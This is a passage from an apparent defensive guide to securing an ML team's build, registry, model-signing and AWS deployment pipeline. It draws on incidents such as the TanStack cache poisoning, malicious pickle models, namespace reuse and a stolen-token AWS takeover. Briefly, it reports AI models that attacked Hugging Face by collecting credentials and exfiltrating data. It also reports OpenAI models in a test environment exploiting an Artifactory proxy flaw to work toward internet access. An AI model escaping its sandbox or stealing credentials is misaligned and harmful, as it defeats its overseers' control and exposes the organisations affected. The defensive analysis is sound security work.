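| Same virtual machine, never switched off | 720 hours × $2 | $1,440 |
| Own machine | $14,400 over 36 months, plus $100 for power | $500 |

The clean start adds half an hour each night, which comes to $30 a month. Renting the GPU is cheaper than buying one until the team needs it for 250 hours a month, or a little over eight hours a night. A team that trains around the clock should probably buy.

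The classifier team has already bought its machine, though, so the fair comparison is $330 against $100 for power. The team could reasonably keep the machine and run each training job in a new container, with the photographs mounted read-only and no access to the host's container software. This provides weaker isolation than a new virtual machine, but it removes most of what one job could leave for the next. GitHub announced a charge for jobs on machines that customers run themselves and then postponed it, so the cost of keeping the machine could still rise.

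### Separate pools for untrusted and release jobs

If code from outside contributors has to run on special hardware, it should run on machines reserved for it. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* warns against running releases on a self-hosted agent that pull requests can access, and recommends GitHub-hosted agents for releases.

Labels don't isolate build agents, because an outsider can edit a GitHub workflow file in a pull request, including the label that selects the agent. By default, any workflow in a repository can use any agent attached to that repository. An administrator has to restrict access on the agents' side, by putting agents in groups and specifying which repositories and workflows may use each group. GitHub recommends using self-hosted agents only with private repositories.

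The classifier team could run its tests on rented agents and reserve the GPU machine for training from the main branch. If it wants to test pull requests to its public cropping library on a GPU, it should rent a GPU for those jobs. Data processing should have its own pool of agents because it opens files from outside the company. Rapid7, a security company, recommends isolating such agents so that an intruder who takes over one can't reach the rest.

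Separate pools require more machines, some of which will sit idle. They also don't control who can start a job. PyTorch's weekly workflow already ran on a different machine from the one the researchers had taken over, but they could still get its secrets by starting it with a stolen token. A malicious change will also run in the release pool if a reviewer approves it.

### Separate caches

Six weeks after the TanStack attack, GitHub closed the route that the attacker had used. Since 26 June 2026, jobs that an outsider can trigger in the default branch's context, including `pull_request_target` jobs, have been able to read the default branch's cache but not write to it. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) lists the events whose jobs can still write to it, including pushes and schedules. If a job tries to save files to the cache without permission, it logs a warning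 and continues.

The classifier's nightly workflow runs on a schedule, so it can still write to the cache. If one of its jobs installs a malicious package, that package could poison the cache for the packaging job the next night. Any trusted workflow that processes text or files from outside carries the same risk. trackr.live also advises companies that run GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted version, to check whether their release has the restriction, because GitHub's announcement doesn't mention Enterprise Server.

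Release jobs are safest when they restore no cache. TanStack switched off its pnpm and GitHub caches after the attack, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. In *Disable automatic caching for sensitive events*, Stillhammer (2026) changed a Python setup component so that it no longer caches automatically when a release, a new tag or a `pull_request_target` event starts the workflow, though users can still turn caching on explicitly. For other jobs, according to GitHub, its `cache-mode` setting can limit each one to the cache access it needs.

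Giving the release cache a different key isn't enough, because anyone who can write to the cache can choose the key. Cache services from other companies also have their own rules. Until September 2025, the cache service run by Depot, which rents out build agents, let any repository in a GitHub organisation read files that another had saved (Depot, *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository*, 2025). A low-security test project could therefore have shared a cache with the release pipeline.

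Without a cache, the packaging job has to download every package, which may add several minutes. The delay hardly matters at 3 a.m., but it would annoy developers waiting for tests, so it makes sense to keep caching for the test jobs. The packaging job still needs to check fresh downloads against the hashes in the lock file. Package installers also keep caches on the GPU machine's own disk, where GitHub's cache rules don't apply.

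Prevention is especially important because cache poisoning is hard to trace. GitHub's audit log records when someone deletes a cache entry through the API, but GitHub documents no event for creating one. The list of cache entries also doesn't show which job saved each entry.

### Blocking the metadata service

Most jobs don't need the cloud's metadata service, but Hugging Face blocked its pods from reaching the service only after the attack. An earlier block would have prevented the models from collecting the node's credentials that way.

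A rule on the agent that blocks access to the cloud metadata service is weak if the job has administrator rights, because a malicious program can remove the rule. The block should be in the cluster's network rules or the cloud provider's settings. AWS, for example, can limit the metadata service's replies to one network hop, which stops them from reaching most containers but not a container that shares the host's network connection.

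Some jobs rely on the metadata service for their cloud login and will fail without it. The classifier's data-processing job could get a temporary login through OIDC instead. If a job must keep using the service, the machine's role should permit only what that job needs, so that anyone who steals the credentials can read photographs but not delete the registry.

The block does not remove any other credentials from the worker. Hugging Face's worker had secrets in its environment variables, and the models got those before they ran any code. The connector account had excessive permissions and would have been just as useful to the models however they had found it.

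### Restricting outbound traffic

A build agent can usually connect to any address on the internet, although most jobs need only a few. An allowlist permits connections to those few and blocks the rest. The TanStack malware sent stolen credentials through the file servers of Session, an encrypted messenger, which few build jobs need to contact. An allowlist on a victim's build agent would have blocked that transfer.

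A network allowlist would not have stopped the malicious TanStack releases themselves, because the release job had to be able to reach npm. It also would not have stopped Gheist, which sent secrets out through GitHub. The models that attacked Hugging Face sent commands and data through paste sites, request-capture services and public datasets on Hugging Face. An allowlist could have blocked the paste sites and request-capture services, but the dataset worker presumably needed access to Hugging Face.

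Training is the easiest job to restrict with a network allowlist, because the classifier's GPU machine needs little beyond the storage and CI/CD services once its software is installed. Data processing needs the storage service and the model service. The packaging job is harder to restrict, since it downloads packages from several sources whose addresses change. Recording connections for a few weeks before blocking any makes it less likely that a missing package mirror will break a build and lead someone to disable the allowlist.

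Many companies send all downloads through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies, so build agents need no direct internet access. OpenAI used this arrangement in an environment where it was testing its models. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, Artifactory, and used it to begin working their way to a machine with internet access. An agent that can connect only to a proxy is still much easier to monitor than one that can connect to thousands of servers, but the proxy needs security fixes as urgently as any public-facing server.

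## Protecting and verifying packages, containers and models in registries

A clean build agent protects an artifact only until the job uploads it to the registry. Production then runs whatever file the registry returns for the requested name, so an attacker who can change that file can compromise production without touching the pipeline.

### How a registry comes to serve the wrong file

The simplest attack is an upload with a stolen token. SLSA's example is Codecov, whose software measures how much of a program its tests cover. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the cloud storage that Codecov's users downloaded from directly. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 and the second pair of Ultralytics releases reached PyPI in much the same way. The projects' own pipelines had built none of these files, so checking each file's origin would have exposed them.

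A moved tag, such as "latest" in the classifier team's registry, is harder to notice because the name stays the same. After production fetches the malicious image, the thief can point the tag back to the original image before anyone arrives at work.

In the other two attacks, the victim downloads from someone else's registry. An attacker can take over the name of a model that people already use, or upload a model file that runs code when someone loads it.

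### Model names with new owners

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and name, in the form `author/model`. When an organisation deletes its account, anyone can re-register the author name and upload a model under the old address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) investigated this for Unit 42 in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

If the author deletes the account, downloads fail, and users may notice before an attacker registers the name. The danger is greater when the author first transfers the model to another account, perhaps after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working and users have little reason to update it. If the old account is later deleted, the redirect continues until an attacker registers the name. The same code then downloads the attacker's model, with no interruption to alert users.

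Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry each offered several Hugging Face models whose author accounts no longer existed. They registered one of these account names from each platform and uploaded models that opened a connection back to their servers. Both platforms deployed the models. On Vertex AI, the researchers got into a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. On Azure, they got the permissions of the machine that served the model, which gave them a foothold in the customer's environment.

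The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks those models from being deployed. The researchers also found thousands of open-source repositories that referred to names an attacker could register. Their demonstrations show that the attack works, but not how often criminals use it.

Pinning the download to a full commit hash makes it fail if an attacker has registered the name, because the attacker can't create different content with the same hash. A team can also scan the model once and copy it to its own registry, which protects it from deletion as well. The team first has to find every place its code names a model. Saraf and Balassiano found such names in default settings and example notebooks, where a search for ordinary download commands may miss them.

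### How common malicious model files are

Most scanners read a model file without running it and look for functions that often appear in malware. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that instead loads each model in an isolated process, runs it on made-up input, and records its requests to the operating system. It flags a model only if those requests match one of 195 harmful patterns. For example, it flags a model that reads an SSH key and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside server, but not one that only reads the key.

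Researchers scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 105,000 of them on Hugging Face and the rest on ModelScope and Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,600 of the models scanned there. Nineteen of the 41 did nothing harmful until someone used the model, so a scan that only loaded the file would have missed them.

Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests or demonstrations. One of the two was in a repository presented as a language model. The weights should have been about 300 MB, but the file was 10 kB and gave an outsider remote control of any machine that loaded it. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it.

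The table compares ModelShield with four existing scanners. The last two columns use an independent collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Scanner | Detected, of the 41 | Detected, of the 84 | False alarms, of the 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

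The first column overstates ModelShield's performance, because the 41 malicious models are the ones it found. On the independent collection it missed 37, including 23 that ran but did only harmless things, such as printing a message. Others were broken or needed Windows or packages that the test machine lacked. In a separate check of 10,000 models, the four scanners flagged 565, of which Ali and Case confirmed eight as malicious. ModelShield had detected five of those eight, so the true number of malicious models in the large scan is probably higher than 41.

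*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) also ran models instead of just reading them. It flagged 23 of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models on Hugging Face as suspicious, or about 1 in 3,400. Both studies count every model equally, regardless of how many people download it. A team that downloads a well-known model from its original publisher probably faces a lower risk than these rates suggest, provided it has identified the publisher correctly.

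A team can reasonably use both kinds of scanner, since they miss different things. ModelShield takes a median of 12 seconds per model, which is short enough for a pipeline. But it executes any malware in the file, so it needs to run on a disposable machine with no credentials.

### Pickle and safetensors

A pickle file contains instructions that run when the file is loaded and can call almost any function on the machine. A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, and has nothing for the loader to execute. None of the 41 malicious models was a safetensors file; 19 were plain pickle files, and the other 22 were in formats that can contain pickle, such as PyTorch's older format and Joblib.

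Pickle remains in use because it is convenient and so many existing models use it. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked popular Hugging Face repositories for about two years, to March 2025, and predicts that pickle models will remain a risk for the next few years. Some models are also hard to convert to safetensors, which can store the arrays that make up most of a neural network but not the Python objects that a scikit-learn model may consist of.

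The classifier team can save its own weights as safetensors from the start. If it wants a base model that exists only as a pickle file, someone has to load the file once to convert it, and loading it runs any malicious code it contains. The team should therefore convert the file on a throwaway machine, as with the scan.

Safetensors doesn't protect the rest of the repository. A model's author can ship Python code beside the weights, and some libraries have a setting that downloads and runs it. The team should leave that setting off, or review the code and pin its commit. The format also can't prevent someone from changing the weights.

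### Who may read, upload, promote and delete

The classifier team has one registry and one key with full access to it. A safer arrangement has a test registry, where the pipeline puts each night's output, and a production registry, which receives only images that have passed the tests. Moving an image from the test registry to the production registry is called promotion. The team now also stores its weights in the test registry.

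| Identity | Read | Upload | Promote | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and data-processing jobs | No | No | No | No |
| Training job | Test | Weights, test only | No | No |
| Packaging job | Test | No | No | No |
| Upload job | No | Images, test only | No | No |
| Promotion job (new) | Test | No | Test to production | No |
| Deployment job | Production | No | No | No |
| Production servers | Production | No | No | No |
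| Clean-up job (new) | Test | No | No | Test only |
| Two administrators together | Both | No | No | Both |

With these rules, someone who steals the upload job's token can add an image to the test registry but can't release it to customers. The promotion job is now the most valuable target, so it should only check and copy images, and it should run no third-party code. It should copy the exact image that passed the tests, identified by digest, because a rebuilt image would reach production untested.

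Many registries can make a tag immutable, so that it always refers to the content first uploaded under it. The team would then have to give up the "latest" tag, which is useful only because it can be moved to newer images, and tag each image with its date and commit instead. Deployments should still refer to images by digest, because an administrator can turn off the setting that makes tags immutable.

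Fixed tags don't help much if the account that pushes images can also delete a tag and recreate it with different content, so it helps to keep permission to delete separate. This also prevents an attacker who steals the push credentials from deleting the last good version before anyone needs it. Nightly images take up space, so the clean-up job might delete test images after 30 days. Fixed tags don't stop an attacker from pushing a malicious image under a new tag.

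### Signing a three-file model

Access rules limit who can change a file in the registry. A signature lets whoever receives the file detect a change even if the rules fail. Suppose the classifier consists of three files: `model.safetensors` with the weights, `preprocess.json` with the cropping settings, and `labels.json` with the category names. Signing works like this:

1. After the tests pass, the signing tool computes a hash of each file.
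2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this step for a whole model repository.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged. It may also record the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
5. Before a server loads the model, it checks the signature and who made it, computes the three hashes again, and compares them with the manifest.

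Suppose someone with access to the server's storage edits `labels.json` so that the shop lists kitchen knives as toys. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the server | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 8f21…c07a | 8f21…c07a | Yes |
| `preprocess.json` | 41be…9d35 | 41be…9d35 | Yes |
| `labels.json` | d6a0…17f2 | 2c94…e8b1 | No |

The server should refuse the whole model, since the other two files are of little use without correct labels. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature wouldn't match. They could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid, so the check has to specify whose signature it expects.

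Two simpler attacks work against a careless signature check. The attacker can delete the signature, which succeeds if the server accepts unsigned models. The attacker can also restore an older model with its genuine signature, perhaps because it has a weakness that the team has since fixed. To catch this, the server has to check that the model is the version it should be running.

If the team had signed only the weights, the altered labels would have gone unnoticed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that projects commonly sign the weights or the container image but treat templates and configuration files as editable by anyone later. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the paper's attack, which used those files.

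### The OpenSSF format and its adoption

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. One signature covers every file in the model's folder, whatever its format, and can also cover datasets. Teams can use a command-line tool in a workflow or call a Python library from their own code.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI and machine learning, said on OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* that Kaggle's upload library now calls the signing library and that Kaggle checks the signature when it receives the model. A model hub can then show a "verified" badge for users who trust the hub, while others can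 check the signature themselves.

The biggest gap is when a model is loaded. PyTorch and JAX don't yet block models whose signatures fail verification, though Maruseac hopes they one day will. Until then, teams have to add the check to their own serving code, and they can forget to do it.

Version 2 of the format is meant to let one file hold several claims about a model, such as its test score or the model it was derived from. Each claim now needs its own file, so a model with a long history could end up with dozens. The working group hasn't settled on the new format. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, but then someone could remove an inconvenient claim by deleting its line.

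### A stored key or a workflow's identity

Signing requires a private key, and a key stored in the pipeline's settings can be stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to store one. The job proves its identity through OIDC, as it does for trusted publishing, and receives a short-lived certificate that names the workflow. It signs with a temporary key, then deletes the key. The certificate and signature go in a bundle, and *Sentry* (2025) explains that anyone can check this bundle using Sigstore's public log.

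| | Stored signing key | Workflow's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Kept between runs | Private key | Nothing |
| A thief's opportunity | Sign anything, anywhere, until users stop trusting the key | Sign while controlling a matching job or holding its token |
| The check specifies | A public key | A workflow and the service that vouches for it |
| Depends on | Safe storage and a way to revoke the key | The CI/CD service and Sigstore |
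| Public record | None needed | Repository and workflow names, unless the company runs its own Sigstore |

OpenSSF recommends Sigstore and supports stored keys mainly for organisations that haven't adopted it. The classifier team would probably do best to sign with the workflow's identity, if it doesn't mind the names in the log being public. A team whose servers have no internet access may prefer a stored key. Since version 1.1, the OpenSSF tool can sign with a key held on a hardware device, which prevents a thief from copying the key. Malicious code in a job with access to the device could still use it to sign a bad model.

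### SLSA's build levels

A plain signature shows who signed an artifact, and a provenance attestation adds a record of how the pipeline built it. That record is more trustworthy when an attacker could not easily have influenced it, and SLSA's *Build* track grades this protection in three levels.

| Build level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build happened, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong commit |
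| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the artifact after the build |
| 3 | Builds can't influence each other or reach the signing key | Tampering during the build |

If the classifier's packaging job wrote a text file with its commit and settings, the image could reach level 1. The file would help the team trace a bug, but anyone who could replace the image could replace the file too. Level 2 would have exposed the Codecov upload, because the attacker couldn't have produced a record signed by Codecov's build service.

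Level 3 usually requires changes to the build service. On GitHub, a project can currently work towards it by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own build steps. This gives developers less opportunity to interfere with the build, but everyone has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. The classifier's weights couldn't reach level 3 on the reused GPU machine, because one night's job can leave files there for the next.

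SLSA's build levels don't cover the quality of the source code, so version 1.2 added a Source Track with four levels. Level 1 requires version control. At level 2, the code host keeps a reliable history of who changed each branch and when, and nobody can rewrite that history or move a release tag. Level 3 requires evidence that the project's rules, such as passing tests before a merge, applied continuously. If an administrator temporarily disables a rule, the record of continuous enforcement for that rule restarts from the next commit.

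Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, including any edits made during the review. A project can exempt automated accounts such as Dependabot, which makes those accounts attractive to attackers.

### TanStack's valid attestations

After the TanStack attack, several reports described the malicious packages as having valid SLSA level 3 attestations. The SLSA project agrees that the attestations were valid but disputes the level. They correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow on the main branch and GitHub's hosted build agents. Because they looked exactly like the attestations on genuine releases, a user who checked all three details would still have installed the malware.

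According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2. This helps against impostor packages because an attacker can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control. But level 2 doesn't require the isolation between builds that would have kept the poisoned cache out of the release job.

The Source Track probably wouldn't have helped, because the attacker never changed TanStack's main branch, but checking the workflow run might have. The packages in this attack were published by failed runs, and SLSA estimates that an alert on such packages would have caught the attack within minutes. Standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether the run failed. An attacker who controls the job could also easily evade the alert by letting the job finish normally.

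### Where to check and what to demand

An attestation protects users only if someone checks it. The registry can check it at upload and reject anything from the wrong source, which benefits every user. But that check doesn't help if an attacker later takes over the registry, so whoever downloads the artifact should check the attestation again.

For the classifier team, the most important check is at deployment. The production cluster can block any image that lacks the right attestation from starting, including images that someone deploys by hand outside the pipeline.

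The server makes the last check when it loads the model. This check matters most if the weights are stored outside the image or have been on a disk for months. Hashing a 10 GB file at 500 MB a second adds 20 seconds to each start, which is easily acceptable for a server that starts once a day. A service that adds new servers every few minutes might instead check the model once after downloading it and keep it in read-only storage. Maruseac also describes this option.

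A valid signature is only the first requirement. The deployment check should also demand that:

- the signer is the nightly workflow in `shop/classifier` on the main branch, and not just any job in the company;
- the build ran on the expected service, at the level the team has decided to trust;
- the digest is the one that passed the tests;
- the build's parameters have their expected values, with no unfamiliar ones added;
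- the workflow run succeeded;
- the version is at least as new as the current one, unless someone has chosen to go back.

SLSA recommends the checks on the builder, source and parameters. It advises rejecting unfamiliar parameters because an attacker who can start a build might use one to change the result without touching the source. The model check should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because a loader may load it automatically.

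Outside models often come with no statement of who should have signed them or where they should come from. The team can record the signer and source of the first version it accepts, then investigate if either changes in a later version. This doesn't help if the first version was malicious.

Strict checks will sometimes block a good image, for example after someone renames the workflow. It makes sense to run them in warn-only mode for a few weeks before enforcing them. Otherwise the first false alarm may come during an urgent fix, and whoever is on duty will turn the checks off.

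### What no signature shows

A signature made after training covers whatever the training produced. If an attacker planted a backdoor by adding photographs to the classifier's training set, the pipeline would still hash and sign the weights, and every check would pass. The same would happen with malicious source code that a reviewer had approved. LiteLLM has acknowledged that its pipeline built and signed a malicious release in October 2026, a separate incident from the stolen-token uploads in March.

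A signature also does not show that the signer is honest or that the packages used in the build can be trusted. SLSA levels apply to each artifact separately, so a level 3 image can contain a library with no provenance.

Signing earlier in the process leaves less opportunity for undetected tampering. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, which the job later used to restart. If the job had signed each checkpoint and verified the signature before restarting, it could have detected the change. The classifier team could do this on its GPU machine, although malicious code in the training job could still sign bad checkpoints.

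Provenance can also speed up the response to poisoned data once someone has discovered it. If each model's record includes the digest of its training set, the team can look up every model trained on the bad photographs. Maruseac describes using GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that collects such records, to find models trained on outdated data, and the same search would work for poisoned data.

### Rebuilding software and retraining models

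For ordinary software, an independent rebuild on separate machines is a stronger check than any signature. A rebuild of TanStack's packages wouldn't have used the poisoned cache, so its output wouldn't have matched the malicious packages. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of packages in one Debian Linux release rebuild to exactly the same bytes.

Trained weights are harder to reproduce because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits a sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware, and training repeats this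 billions of times.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes deterministic training from reproducible training, which people often confuse. A deterministic run gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a reproducible run also gives the same result on different hardware. An independent checker usually needs reproducibility, but most machine-learning frameworks only have a setting for determinism.

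Deterministic training and exact reproduction of GPU calculations on other hardware are becoming more practical. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end. It also cites work in which fixing the order of calculation reduced the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, by about 20%. *Hawkeye* (2026) exactly reproduced the matrix multiplication of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, though a full training run also involves other operations.

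*OPEN-1B* goes furthest by letting anyone recompute any single step of the model's initial training on common hardware, from NVIDIA GPUs to Apple computers, and compare the result. Checking a few steps takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but a small sample can easily miss a careful attacker's changes. If someone tampered with one step in 10,000, an auditor who checked 100 steps at random would have a 1% chance of finding it.

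A developer's signature on a model doesn't cover even a simple conversion of its weights. Many people run quantized models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Someone other than the original developer often makes the quantized file. That person can sign it, but the signature doesn't prove that the file was faithfully converted from the original weights.

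Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None recorded enough about the build for an outsider to reproduce the file with certainty. They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. The published information was enough to reproduce one of them. When they added a compiler setting and the exact number format of each group of weights, seven of the eight matched the originals on Intel-type processors.

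Most of the gap therefore comes from incomplete record-keeping. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made the tested platforms agree, with no measurable loss of quality. Publishers would also need to release their calibration data, the measurements that guide the rounding. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these for one model from the same text, the values differed by about 0.006%, but that changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights.

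Liu and Tsai tested statistical checks that accept a rebuilt model if it is close enough to the original. The checks detected random tampering above a certain amount but missed a small, targeted edit. Only an exact match rules out a change during the conversion. Even an exact match can't reveal a backdoor in the original weights, because a faithful rebuild would copy it.

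## Giving deployments restricted identities instead of administrator keys

Signatures and registry rules protect the classifier only if an attacker has to go through the registry. The team's deployment job still uses the cloud administrator's key. Anyone who stole that key could turn off the signature check, replace the model directly and copy all the photographs.

A team can restrict how long a deployment identity's credentials work, who can use them, and what they can do. An administrator key lets anyone who has a copy do anything in the account until someone revokes it.

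### Sixty hours instead of 8,760

A standing key works all the time. A team can instead use OIDC to get a temporary credential for each deployment. If it deploys 20 times a month and each credential lasts 15 minutes, its credentials work for five hours a month, which is less than 1% of the time.

An AWS role session lasts an hour by default and can be set as short as 15 minutes. With 15-minute sessions, the classifier team's nightly deployments would use credentials that are valid for a total of about 91 hours a year. A team that deployed 20 times a month and kept the default would have valid credentials for 240 hours a year.

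A thief who can start a deployment job gets around the time limit, because each new job gets a new login.

### From a GitHub token to an administrator role

In 2025, an attacker that Google calls UNC6426 used a company's OIDC login to take over its AWS account. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the case, which Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated, but doesn't name the company.

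The intrusion began with Nx, a popular set of JavaScript build tools. In August 2025, an unknown group exploited a vulnerable `pull_request_target` workflow in the project and published versions of Nx that stole credentials, according to The Hacker News (2026). When an employee of the company opened a code editor with an Nx plug-in, it triggered an update that ran the malware. The malware tried to use an AI tool on the employee's computer to find files worth stealing. It also copied the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository.

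Two days later, UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub repositories. It used Nord Stream, an open-source tool that extracts secrets by adding workflows, to obtain the credentials of a GitHub service account. On the third day after the theft, it used that account to log in to AWS through OIDC and received temporary credentials for a role called `Github-Actions-CloudFormation`.

CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates servers, databases and other resources from a template. The attackers submitted a template whose only purpose was to create a new role with AWS's `AdministratorAccess` policy. AWS requires anyone who submits such a template to confirm that it may create roles, which the attackers did. They had gone from a stolen GitHub token to full control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours.

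With the new role, the attackers copied files from storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. They also made all of the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company detected the activity three days after the first theft and quickly removed the attackers' access.

A shorter login would hardly have helped. Submitting a template takes minutes, and the administrator role didn't expire with the login that created it.

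### The permission that mattered

The deployment role could create other roles (`iam:CreateRole`) and give them permissions (`iam:AttachRolePolicy`). CloudFormation normally acts with the permissions of whoever submits the template, so a permission policy without those two actions would have made the request fail. Google Cloud recommends that no pipeline have these permissions permanently, and concludes that this would have significantly delayed the attackers or blocked them entirely.

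Google Cloud also recommends letting a pipeline update existing CloudFormation stacks (sets of resources managed from one template) but not create new ones. If the pipeline can still create roles, an update can add a new role to an existing stack, so this restriction is weaker than it sounds. Some stacks also have their own role, which CloudFormation uses instead of the caller's, so a team has to check that role too.

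A pipeline that can update a production stack may be able to delete the servers in it, even if it can't create roles. The narrower policy would have stopped the attackers from becoming administrators but might not have prevented all the damage.

Google's report doesn't include the role's trust policy. Since Nord Stream works by adding workflows, a policy that accepted only jobs from a protected environment might have stopped the attackers before they reached AWS. That policy would have failed if the service account could change the environment's rules.

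### A trust policy for the deployment job

Suppose the classifier runs on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform, behind an endpoint. An endpoint is an address that accepts photographs and returns categories, together with the servers that do the work. The team creates a GitHub environment called `production` that accepts jobs only from the main branch, and only the deployment job uses it. It then gives a new AWS role this trust policy, in which the account and repository numbers are invented:

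```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "ClassifierDeploymentJob",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::222233334444:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
    },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:shop/classifier:environment:production",
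        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:repository_id": "456789",
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `Principal` line limits accepted identity tokens to those issued by GitHub, and all four conditions must also match. The subject (`sub`) must contain the right repository and environment, `ref` must be the main branch, and the audience (`aud`) must be AWS. The fourth condition checks `repository_id`, a permanent number, so someone who took over the name `shop/classifier` still couldn't use the role.

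On 2 February, AWS (2026) began to support more of GitHub's claims, including the branch. This makes it possible to check both the branch and the environment, which the default subject doesn't allow. The branch condition protects the role even if someone loosens the environment's rules. A note in GitHub's setup guide that AWS doesn't support custom claims appears to be out of date.

AWS rejects any new GitHub policy that doesn't check the subject, although a sample policy on its page about the new conditions omits that check. The subject must also match the format the repository uses. In GitHub's newer format, which includes ID numbers, the classifier's subject would be `repo:shop@123456/classifier@456789:environment:production`.

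A team can also restrict a role to one workflow file. Terrateam's *Hardening AWS OIDC*, a guide for users of its infrastructure tool, recommends this because a rule for the whole repository also lets any workflow added later use the role. This restriction would add little here, since the classifier's six jobs share one file. AWS can also check the workflow's name, but anyone who can add a workflow can copy the name.

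AWS checks these claims only when the job logs in. A thief who copies the temporary credentials out of the job can use them from another computer until they expire. Google Cloud argues that a rule restricting where requests may come from would have prevented UNC6426 from copying data or shutting down servers, even with stolen credentials. Such a rule is harder to apply to the classifier's deployment job, which runs on a rented agent whose address changes.

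### Wildcards

An asterisk in a trust policy can stand for any text. In AWS, it does so under the `StringLike` operator, but under `StringEquals`, which the policy above uses, it matches only a literal asterisk. The table shows how much an asterisk can widen a subject rule.

| Subject rule | Jobs that can use the role |
|---|---|
| `repo:shop/classifier:environment:production` | Jobs in that environment |
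| `repo:shop/classifier:*` | Jobs on any branch or in any environment of the repository |
| `repo:shop/*` | Jobs in any of the company's repositories |
| `repo:shop*` | Also jobs in other organisations whose names begin with "shop" |
| None | Any job on GitHub |

The fourth rule is an easy typing mistake. It would accept an organisation called `shop-deals`, which anyone could register.

Leaving a form incomplete can also easily create a broad rule. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* explains that the repository and branch fields are optional, and that AWS fills any left blank with a wildcard. A developer who enters only the organisation's name therefore lets every repository in the organisation use the role.

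In 2023, several groups of researchers found companies whose policies had no subject rule, according to Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*. Any GitHub user could log in to those companies' roles. AWS now refuses to save such a policy, but existing policies are exempt from this check, according to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*. A role created in 2022 and not edited since may therefore still accept jobs from strangers.

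### What the deployment job may do

To release a new version on SageMaker, the deployment job registers a model, a record of the container image and the role its servers will use. It then creates an endpoint configuration, which sets the number and type of servers, and switches the endpoint to that configuration. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI API Permissions* lists the permission each step needs. The job also reads the image from the registry to check its signature.

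| Rule | Actions | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `sagemaker:UpdateEndpoint`, `sagemaker:DescribeEndpoint` | The endpoint `classifier` |
| Allow | `sagemaker:CreateModel`, `sagemaker:CreateEndpointConfig` | Models and configurations whose names begin with `classifier-` |
| Allow | `iam:PassRole` | The role `classifier-serving`, for use by SageMaker only |
| Allow | `ecr:BatchGetImage`, `ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer` | The registry path `production/classifier` |
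| Allow | `ecr:GetAuthorizationToken` | The registry login, which AWS can't limit to one path |
| Deny | `iam:CreateRole`, `iam:AttachRolePolicy`, `iam:PutRolePolicy`, `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` | All roles |
| Deny | All storage actions | The training photographs |

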